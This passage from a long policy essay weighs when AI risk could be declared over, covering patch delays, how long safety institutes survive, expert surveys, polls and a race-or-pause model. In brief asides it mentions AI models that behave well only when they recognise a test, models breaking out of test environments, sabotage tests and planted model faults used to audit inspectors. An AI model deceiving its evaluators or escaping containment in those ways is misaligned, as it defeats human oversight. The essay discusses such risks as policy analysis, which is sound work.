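Certain malformed data could make Brotli write past the end of a small area of memory. An attacker could use this to crash a program or possibly take it over. A Google engineer fixed the source code on 27 February 2026. According to iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js*, he described the change as a way to "detect and report invalid stream earlier" and did not mention security. Google published no new version, so other programs continued to include the faulty code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's own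 defences that autumn, in which the company's AI agents found that attackers could exploit the flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Google corrects the source code | 0 |
| 21 October | Google releases the corrected versions, and Node.js, a widely used web program, discloses the flaw | 236 |
| 22 October | Someone publishes code that demonstrates an attack | 237 |
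| 26 October | The security firm ELLIO reports attempts to exploit the flaw | 241 |

The fix took almost eight months to reach a release, longer than the 4-to-7-month window, and most users could not begin installing it until then. Cybernews' *Google Brotli flaw leaves 90% of the cloud exposed* reports that in late October the security firm Wiz found vulnerable components in 91 percent of cloud environments. Two widely used versions of Linux still had no fix. Many programs carry their own copy of Brotli, so an organisation could update one copy and overlook several others. Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) reports that some older versions of Node.js will never receive a fix because their developers no longer support them.

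The flaw may have been less dangerous than these figures suggest. A program with the faulty code is at risk only if it opens compressed data from an attacker. Red Hat, a major Linux supplier, had seen no reliable public method of using the flaw to take over a machine. However, researchers at the security firm Imperva did take over a machine running one official version of Node.js, after several attempts.

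The case also gives defenders some reason for hope. Most of the delay came before anyone recognised the mistake as a security flaw. After OpenAI reported it, maintainers of most of the affected projects released fixes within about a week. AI made the discovery, and if software companies had similar models check every unreleased correction, an eight-month delay might shrink to days. But the correction had been public since February, so an attacker with such a model could have made the same discovery. Once the flaw was public, attack code appeared within a day. The NCSC now tells organisations to patch within hours.

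We can't infer from Brotli how long repairs usually take, since it attracted attention partly because so much went wrong. Even a short average repair time would not be enough, because some machines could stay vulnerable for much longer. Suppose that 5 percent of vulnerable machines are never repaired, and that each month organisations repair half of the others that are still vulnerable. Half of all the machines would be repaired in little more than a month, but 11 percent would still be vulnerable after four months and nearly 6 percent after seven, when open-weight models have caught up.

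### What would support an all-clear

Cyber defence would support an all-clear if it held for years against the next generation of models, even in the systems that people repair most slowly. To test whether defences hold against new models, inspectors could freeze a network's defences and then attack it with models developed later. If the defences survived ten new generations in a row, the chance that the next would break them could still be as high as 26 percent, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. If a new generation arrived every four months, even this modest assurance would take more than three years.

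Inspectors would also need a reason to expect the defences to hold. For a small program, this might be a mathematical proof that it can never write outside its own memory, which would rule out flaws like Brotli's however skilled the attacker. Large networks contain far too much old software for anyone to prove all of it safe soon.

The systems that are slowest to be repaired matter because attackers can choose their targets. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that exploits long-standing weaknesses. Haigh advises replacing any internet-facing system that its owner can't scan, patch or monitor, or taking it offline. This would remove the machines that never get repaired, but a hospital may be unable to switch off an old system that its patients depend on. Inspectors would have to measure how quickly hospitals and water companies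 make repairs, because they would learn little about the places most at risk from the figures of well-run technology firms.

The evidence has to cover several years because attackers may take time to adopt new tools, so a quiet year could mean only that they had not adopted them yet. Attack capabilities would also have to improve more slowly, or defence would have to improve faster to keep up. UK AISI said in December it had no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

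### Biology and other fields that may favour attack

MIRI objects that some technologies favour attack, so better AI for everyone could leave defenders worse off. Software partly favours attack, because an attacker needs only one open flaw while the defender has to close them all. Suppose 50 serious flaws are discovered in a year, and an organisation has a 2 percent chance of leaving each one open too long. If the chances are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of leaving at least one open too long.

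Defenders can reply that they have advantages too. They control the network and can disconnect parts of it, they may get access to the best models first, and a single patch can protect every copy of a program. Haigh says that the tools to protect the UK from AI-powered attacks already exist, but the urgency of using them is new. This is a good reply for software, if people do the work in time, but it doesn't show that defenders have similar advantages in other fields.

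Biology is the most worrying case. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to go through design, trials and manufacture first. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. If open-weight biological capabilities lagged by the same 4 to 7 months as cyber capabilities, defenders' head start would end before a vaccine against a new disease was ready. Air filtration and stocks of protective masks work against unforeseen diseases, but governments would have to install or buy them years in advance.

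Progress in biology is also harder to measure. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, but researchers studying whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work have to recruit people and observe them at the bench, which can take weeks or months. Developers may have released a stronger model by the time the results appear. UK AISI also warns that its figures for the open-weight lag apply only to cyber capabilities. A body considering an all-clear would therefore need separate evidence about biology, which would probably take longer to get.

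If even one dangerous field continued to favour attack, defence alone could not end the acute risk period. Governments would also have to restrict the dangerous technology. Convergence Analysis concedes that if this required international cooperation to slow offensive AI, defensive acceleration would face the same strategic obstacles as a moratorium.

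## Safety institutes and AI laws: whether institutions last and what is lost when they are dismantled

An all-clear that relies on restrictions, inspections and software repairs is partly a forecast that the organisations responsible for them will still exist and be competent for as long as the danger could return.

Today's AI safety bodies are too new for their record to support a forecast of how long they will last. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, three years without a closure rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 63 percent a year. A better estimate has to draw on how the institutes have fared so far and on how long older organisations have lasted.

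### Two institutes since 2023

The British and American safety institutes both began as teams inside government departments, and they tested frontier models with the developers' consent. No statute created either institute, so a minister could change its work without asking a legislature. Both countries then changed government, Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025.

In February 2025, the British government renamed UK AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and told it to focus on serious harms, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. This was a loss for people worried about discrimination by algorithms, but the institute's work on catastrophic risk continued. Since then, it has built the Zero Energy network and run the sabotage tests on Claude Opus 5.

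The American institute has been less stable. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a turn away from regulation. The center kept the task of testing models for national security risks. In April 2026, it got a new director who lost the job within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the next director resigned in July after three months. The head of the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then took over as acting director.

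By October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it still had no permanent head. ABC News puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress had been asking why since August.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later said anonymously that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps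 more money.

Both could be right, but the critics' worry matters more for an all-clear. Suppose a body would announce that the risk is low 90 percent of the time when it is low, and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should come away from the announcement thinking there is only a 53 percent chance that the risk is low. A bigger budget does little to help if the body isn't free to publish bad news.

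### The European delay and the American state laws

A statute should be harder to undo than a minister's decision, and much harder than a company's pledge, which the company can withdraw by itself. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is a test of this. It places duties on those who make or use "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess who should get credit. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

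The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It did not claim that high-risk AI had become safer. The delay also had little effect on the rules most directly relevant to catastrophe, because the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Still, legislators postponed a major safeguard for administrative reasons six days before it was due to start. If a safeguard is lifted on the promise that the law will restore it on a fixed date, that date could be postponed too.

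Some US state legislatures, including those of New York and Illinois, have passed new AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. New York would still be entitled to its incident reports if CAISI closed, and opponents of such laws have to win in more than one legislature.

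But Congress could override every state AI law with a single act, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Having laws in several states protects well against one state changing its mind, but it offers little protection if the federal government does.

### How long public bodies last

US federal agencies are often terminated, despite government agencies' reputation for lasting forever. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) used the US government's manual, which lists the agencies it has closed, and found that 251 of 426 federal agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by the end of 1997. (That is 59 percent, though the paper gives 62.) A change of name alone did not count as termination, but a change of name, location and function together did, even where the staff carried on elsewhere. The figure therefore overstates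 how often the work stopped.

Politics explained many of the closures. In a given year, an agency was about 67 percent more likely to end if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it began. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. CAISI has both disadvantages, since a Democratic administration set up the original institute without a statute and a Republican administration is now in office. Performing well may not protect it much either. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close those that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that met their targets were no less likely to be closed than the rest.

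A second study of American agencies, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), estimated that a regulatory agency has about a 48 percent chance of surviving 50 years, and any other agency about 25 percent. If the risk were the same every year, about 1.5 percent of regulatory agencies and 2.7 percent of other agencies would fail each year.

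At 2 percent a year, a round number between them, the chance that a body lasts 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If two bodies each face this risk independently, the chance that both fail within 50 years is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 40 percent, so the chance that at least one survives is about 60 percent.

The two risks are unlikely to be independent, however. If half of each body's yearly risk came from events that would end both, such as a war, the chance that at least one survives would drop to about 51 percent. If they always failed together, it would fall back to 36 percent. Shared shocks do happen, as in the 1940s, when about 29 percent of the world's intergovernmental organisations ended, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. A British and an American institute are less exposed to the same election than two American ones would be, but both need the cooperation of the same few American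 developers.

Lewis's estimates also imply that, other things being equal, agencies created by statute last about 1.6 times as long as other agencies. Agencies whose leaders serve fixed terms last about 1.5 times as long, though the evidence for this is weaker. Agencies exempt from normal review by the president's budget office last about four times as long, but this figure is probably too high. Some agencies gained the exemption only after they had been running for a while, so they had to survive long enough to get it, and Lewis couldn't separate them from agencies that had it from the start.

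### Organisations that exist but no longer act

An AI treaty would need an international body, and many of those have failed too. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half were gone within 20. Organisations with worldwide membership have survived best, as have those with scientific or technical tasks, while security organisations have tended to survive worst. The inspectorate in MIRI's draft treaty would do technical work for a security agreement between two rivals, so it is unclear which record applies.

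Organisations with many members are also more likely to survive, but this may be because successful organisations attract members. Importance seems to help too. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones, though it identifies 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

An organisation can also stop working while it still formally exists. In November 1936, Germany withdrew from the conventions behind the international commissions that managed several of Europe's rivers. The commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube never met again, although nobody officially dissolved them (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021).

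Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, tried to measure how often international organisations survive without doing their job. She studied 70 organisations meant to promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded with one another at least as much as their wealth, distance and shared history would predict. If it kept up some activity but trade fell short, she called it a zombie. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. Someone who checked only whether the organisations were still active would have passed nine out of ten, though only about half were doing their job.

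The test is rough, because trade depends on much besides a secretariat, and a body that fails to promote trade may be useful in other ways. A similar test would be even harder to define for an AI inspectorate. Economists can measure trade, but an inspectorate that works well and one that has stopped looking for problems may both report that they found none.

Gray found that living organisations tended to have more freedom to act and headquarters in cities where skilled people would want to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship allowance the US State Department pays its staff there, which is only a proxy for the quality of an organisation's employees. Her example is the Caribbean Community, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana. The secretariat had once attracted the region's best people, but a 2012 report described committed but ageing senior staff, many past retirement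 age, with few people below them who could take over. For an AI institute, the obstacle to hiring is more likely to be pay, because people who can test a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one.

Gray observes that zombie organisations often rename themselves. The organisation for cooperation in Central Asia went through five versions in about 20 years and achieved little. But a new name is weak evidence of decline, since UK AISI was renamed too.

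### What an outsider could check

A body considering an all-clear would want to judge whether an institution will last without relying on the institution's own account. The research and the recent cases suggest five observable signs.

| What to check | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate that only a legislature can remove | No founding statute | No founding statute |
| Funding that does not depend on the government of the day | No; about $80 million a year from the government | No; $10 million a year from the government |
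| Access to models before release | Yes, with developers' consent | Yes, as part of the administration's testing framework |
| Staff able to test the models | Yes; it builds its own test networks and publishes results | Unclear; staff have left and publication has stopped |
| Survival of a change of government | Yes, in 2024, with a new name later | Yes, in 2025, with two new names since |

UK AISI does well on the signs of present competence but badly on the legal and financial ones, which are better evidence of how it will fare in the distant future. Its access to models is also less secure than it looks. Without a legal right of access, it relies on developers to share their models voluntarily, and a developer has most reason to stop when it expects bad results.

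Surviving one election is only modest evidence that the UK institute will last. The Labour government that took over in 2024 didn't oppose it, so nobody knows whether it would survive a government that did. Staff ability is easier to test. Every year, an outside group could give the institute a model with a hidden fault and see whether its staff found it. A falling success rate would show that the institute was losing its ability to do its work, long before anyone closed it.

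### How a false all-clear does damage

If governments announce that the acute risk period is over while safeguards are the only thing keeping the risk low, the damage will probably begin with budget cuts. A finance minister who is told the danger has passed has good reason to spend the money elsewhere, and nothing visibly goes wrong after the cut. Specialists then start to leave, and the best may go first because they have the most offers. Those who stay can still write reports but are less likely to find a fault that the developer missed. Eventually the reports stop too. CAISSI's reports stopped even though nobody had declared the danger over, so this can also happen without an all-clear.

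Once a government declares the acute risk period over, a developer who wants to train a riskier model no longer has to show that it is safe. Instead, anyone who thinks it unsafe has to show that the declaration was wrong, and needs test results that nobody collects any more. Former inspectors could still warn of danger, but people might suspect them of wanting their old jobs back. Governments would therefore notice a renewed danger late, and would then need time to pass laws, find money and train staff before the safeguards worked again.

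A simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much risk a false all-clear could add. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year with safeguards and 2 percent without them, and that governments take four years to notice the mistake and three more to rebuild the safeguards. Over those seven years, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.014), or 1.4 percent, with the safeguards in place and 1 − e^(−0.14), or 13.1 percent, without them. The false all-clear would therefore add about 12 percentage points.

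| Years to notice and rebuild | Risk rises to 1% a year | To 2% a year | To 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 3.5 points | 9 points |
| 7 | 5 points | 12 points | 28 points |
| 15 | 11 points | 23 points | 50 points |

The risk might not jump at once, because developers would need time to build more dangerous systems. If it rose steadily from 0.2 to 2 percent over the seven years, the added chance would be about 6 percentage points rather than 12. But seven years may be optimistic if the experts have moved on and the developers have got used to working without inspection.

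Governments have more control over how long they take to notice a problem than over the hazard itself. In the main example, noticing after one year instead of four would reduce the added chance from 12 percentage points to about 7. This is a reason to cut the monitoring team last, even after a well-founded all-clear. A team with CAISI's budget would cost $10 million a year, but it would be useful only if it could still test new models and publish its findings.

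The same delay does harm when an institution fails for ordinary political reasons. If a body fails on average once in 50 years of operation, and noticing the failure and rebuilding take seven years, it will be absent about 12 percent of the time. With the hazard rates above, the average risk would then be about 0.42 percent a year, roughly double the rate when the safeguards work.

### Institutions that outlive their purpose

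There is also reason to worry that safety bodies will last too long. A 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had ended. Lewis reasonably objects that this count misses agencies created and abolished between 1923 and 1973, because Kaufman looked only at those existing in one of those two years. But Lewis also says that the government rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to carry on the remaining work.

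Organisations can also find new work. West African governments founded the Economic Community of West African States in 1975 to promote economic integration. It did little to free trade, but it moved into security in 1990 and now has what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping arrangements in Africa. That change benefited the region, but an AI inspectorate looking for new work might start monitoring researchers who posed no danger. Gray cites the economist Peter Bernholz, who argues that failed organisations persist partly because their staff want to keep their jobs and governments find it politically difficult to dissolve something they built.

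This complicates an all-clear, because the inspectors would know the most about whether the danger had passed and also have the most to lose by saying it had. Even an honest inspector who has spent a career looking for hidden dangers may find the remaining ones more alarming than an outsider would.

A given failure rate is more worrying the longer the danger lasts. If 2 percent of safety bodies failed each year, only 36 percent would survive a danger that lasted 50 years, which is far too few. But if the danger ended after ten years, 82 percent would still exist, along with any surveillance powers they had acquired.

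Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the decision to people who don't run the safeguards and by guaranteeing the inspectors other posts. They could also write an expiry date into the law, so that the safeguards would lapse unless legislators renewed them. Of the 218 international organisations that had ceased to exist, only four did so because their founding treaty ran out. But an expiry date would put the burden of proof on those who warn of danger, which is one of the harms of a false all-clear. A fixed review that kept the safeguards unless the reviewers voted to end them would avoid this, but the restrictions would last longer if the reviewers were too timid to end them.

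## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: scientific consensus and public consent as the test

Inspectors' jobs may depend on the danger continuing, so other people may have to judge when it has passed. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, would leave that judgement to scientists and the public. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers would do it safely and keep the result under control, and the public strongly supported developing it.

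At one count, the statement's website had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump. People with such different politics may not agree on what would satisfy them.

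The statement only rules out lifting the prohibition before both conditions are met, so meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift it. Lifting it would not be an all-clear either, because it would allow developers to build superintelligence, which may be the most dangerous step of all. MIRI's conditions for lifting a halt include a consensus that alignment methods work for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute asks for a consensus that people will develop it safely, which is different because scientists could trust a method while doubting that every company would use it.

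### Whose consensus, and on what question

The statement does not specify who counts as a scientist, how many must agree, or who would ask them. The research group AI Impacts runs one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

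If governments defined consensus as 90 percent of researchers putting this risk below 1 percent, the survey results would fall far short. Across three question wordings, 51 percent of researchers gave a risk of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that even the 25th percentile was 1 percent and concludes that the field has no agreement for outsiders to defer to.

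The wording alone can change the result. In the 2023 round of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. If the rule were a simple majority, whoever worded the question could decide whether it was met.

None of these question wordings matches the statement's test. Researchers estimated the risk from all future AI, and a commenter on Hanania's essay suspects that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will restrict it. If researchers gave low estimates because they expected a prohibition to stay in place, lifting it because of those estimates would remove the reason they were low. A useful survey would have researchers estimate the risk if the prohibition ended and a named project went ahead under stated safeguards.

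Individual estimates have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These two figures don't show which of them is more worried.

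The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming they would agree by then, the experts' median date for that agreement was 2050. A panel majority is at least a countable definition of consensus, though people can more easily agree that a system exists than that its successor will be safe.

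The institute also asked whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5 percent of the experts expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 42 percent of the public. These answers don't show how safe respondents think AI is, because someone can think AI will probably do good and still see a 10 percent chance of disaster. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute separately asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. That question leaves out a permanent loss of control that kills fewer people, which the AI Impacts question includes.

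People agree more easily on weaker claims. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They warn that people could lose control of superhuman systems and that a few actors could escape the usual checks on their power. But they give no probability for these outcomes and list reasons why the outcomes might not happen. They agree that governments should prepare urgently, which people with very different risk estimates can accept.

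They also calculate in their paper that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research and nothing else slowed it down. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its survey. If progress were ten times faster, a survey that old would be out of date by more than 17 years of progress at the current pace.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI and superintelligence already exist. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 22 percent thought AGI was already here and 6 percent thought superintelligence was. The sample is small, but a vote on whether superintelligence "will be" safe would mean little to someone who thought it had already arrived.

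Experts could also all agree on the same best guess and still be very unsure of it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### How agreement can mislead

A thousand experts who rely on the same evidence provide fewer than a thousand independent opinions. If the errors in any two estimates have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10 independent estimates, and asking a million more experts would barely improve the accuracy.

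*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The answers clustered around 10 percent, far more closely than those of human researchers. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. Agreement among human experts is similarly weak evidence if they all judge safety from the developers' own system cards, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could mislead all of them at once.

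Employment may also affect what people say. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that executives sound measured in the press but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and it doesn't apply to everyone. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Excluding employees would remove a conflict of interest, but also many of the people who know the systems best, and AI Impacts thinks its survey already has too few of them.

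The choice of experts can matter more than anything they learn. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question differed slightly. But an official who wanted a particular answer could deliberately select experts likely to give it. If 60 members of a panel of 100 think a project is safe, removing 35 of the 40 who disagree raises support to 92 percent without changing anyone's mind.

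Fatigue could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI, and a tenth of each half answers a survey. Years later, the worried ones are tired of repeating themselves and only 4 percent of them reply, while a tenth of the others still do. The survey would then show 29 percent of researchers worried instead of 50 percent.

Some safeguards would help. If a body published dissents in full, readers could see whether anyone had answered them, and dissenters would be harder to drop quietly. The body could also settle the membership and the question before anyone knew the answers. Members of the panel, or of an expert council under a treaty, could agree not to take money from developers or the inspectorate, provided they still had access to the models.

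Scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known would show whose judgement to trust on near-term questions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so the experts may have underestimated the pace of progress.

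Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to score. A common method, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. In a year without a catastrophe, someone who had put the risk at 10 percent would lose 0.01 points and someone who had put it at 1 percent would lose 0.0001. Even if 10 percent were correct, the more optimistic forecaster would score better in nine years out of ten. Panels would do better to score forecasts of lesser events, such as whether the next model will break out of a test environment.

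### What polls can show about public consent

Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the Future of Life Institute's own poll, in which 64 percent of Americans agreed with the statement's position and 5 percent supported the status quo. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Common Dreams and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) report three other polls.

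| Poll | Sample | What it asked, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries | Pause because AI is advanced enough, or continue for its benefits? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |

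These polls show wide support for restrictions, but they don't show whether the public would consent to lifting them. The 68 percent were asked about a pause and a ban together, so some may have wanted only one. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. None of the polls in the table covered China or India, where more than a third of the world's people live.

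A poll also doesn't measure what people would give up. In the YouGov survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles observes that people who fear AI keep using it. In Politico's poll, 44 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause and 40 percent wanted development to continue. But almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

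Future polls may be less trustworthy if AI systems help shape opinion. In the AI Impacts survey, 77 percent of researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about large-scale manipulation of the public. Governments might therefore ask elected legislatures to vote more than once, months apart, rather than rely on one favourable poll.

The public condition matters even though no poll can establish that superintelligence is safe. Scientists can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone should bear it. People might also reject a superintelligence because it would take their jobs or concentrate power, even if scientists considered it safe.

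### Whether the test amounts to a permanent ban

Critics object that nobody could ever meet the test. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it, and the prohibition would keep them from the most direct evidence. The AI Impacts results give this objection some support, since the median estimate of the risk rose between 2023 and 2024, moving further from what the test requires.

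Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, has replied that it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures before developers build something that could cause extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* adds that AI tools could help humanity flourish, so people would not have to give them up while they waited. Unlike some proposals, the statement allows the prohibition to be lifted. The bill in the Data for Progress poll, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, would prohibit superintelligence permanently.

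But a condition for lifting the prohibition is of little use if nobody can tell when it has been met. Governments could promise, for example, to reconsider the prohibition once 80 percent of an independent panel had put the risk from a specified project below 1 percent for three years running. Researchers would fail that test today but could pass it later, using evidence from weaker systems and a better understanding of how those systems work. If researchers still disagreed after decades, superintelligence might really be unsafe, and the prohibition would still be needed. But they might also disagree because large groups rarely agree on anything unprecedented, in which case the prohibition could outlast the danger.

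### When states would keep to a moratorium

Another objection is that governments would cheat long before scientists agreed. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reply with a game-theoretic model in which self-interested states sometimes prefer to pause. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute.

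In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. If one wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C. A winner that raced avoids catastrophe with probability s, set at 0.85. A winner that paused always avoids it, but pausing makes a state less likely to win. A higher σ, which measures technological uncertainty, makes a lead in capability less decisive.

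A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

The rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice is q, which is 0.5 for equal rivals. If W is 1 and σ is 0.1, then B is 1.5 and the threshold for joining a mutual pause is about 1.6. Each state will therefore join if it thinks catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The threshold for pausing while the rival races is about 8.9.

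| Equal rivals | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Inspections could help build that trust. Below the lower threshold, both race. A large lead creates another difficulty. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both made the same choice, it can accept a pause at any positive C, but with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 the laggard will race unless C is above about 3.9.

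Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite the creation of the British and American safety institutes as evidence. The American institute's later troubles make that evidence look weaker. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they model a single decision by two states, whereas real governments could change their minds every year.

The model's mutual pause is also more favorable than a real one, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, with no chance of catastrophe. The model therefore assumes that pausing leads to safe superintelligence, which the scientific consensus would have to establish.

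The formula also implies that partial progress on safety could end a moratorium. Suppose research cuts the risk from racing from 15 to 5 percent, while W and σ stay at 1 and 0.1. The threshold for joining a mutual pause then rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Two equal states that consider catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good would keep the pause at 15 percent risk, but at 5 percent each would race even if the other paused. The moratorium could therefore end while the risk was still far too high for scientists to agree to lift it.

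## Anthropic's withdrawn pause pledge: commercial and political reasons to relax early

Competition can lead companies, as well as states, to abandon restraint. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 because it did not expect its rivals to hold back too, and it did not claim that the danger had passed.

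### How the wording changed

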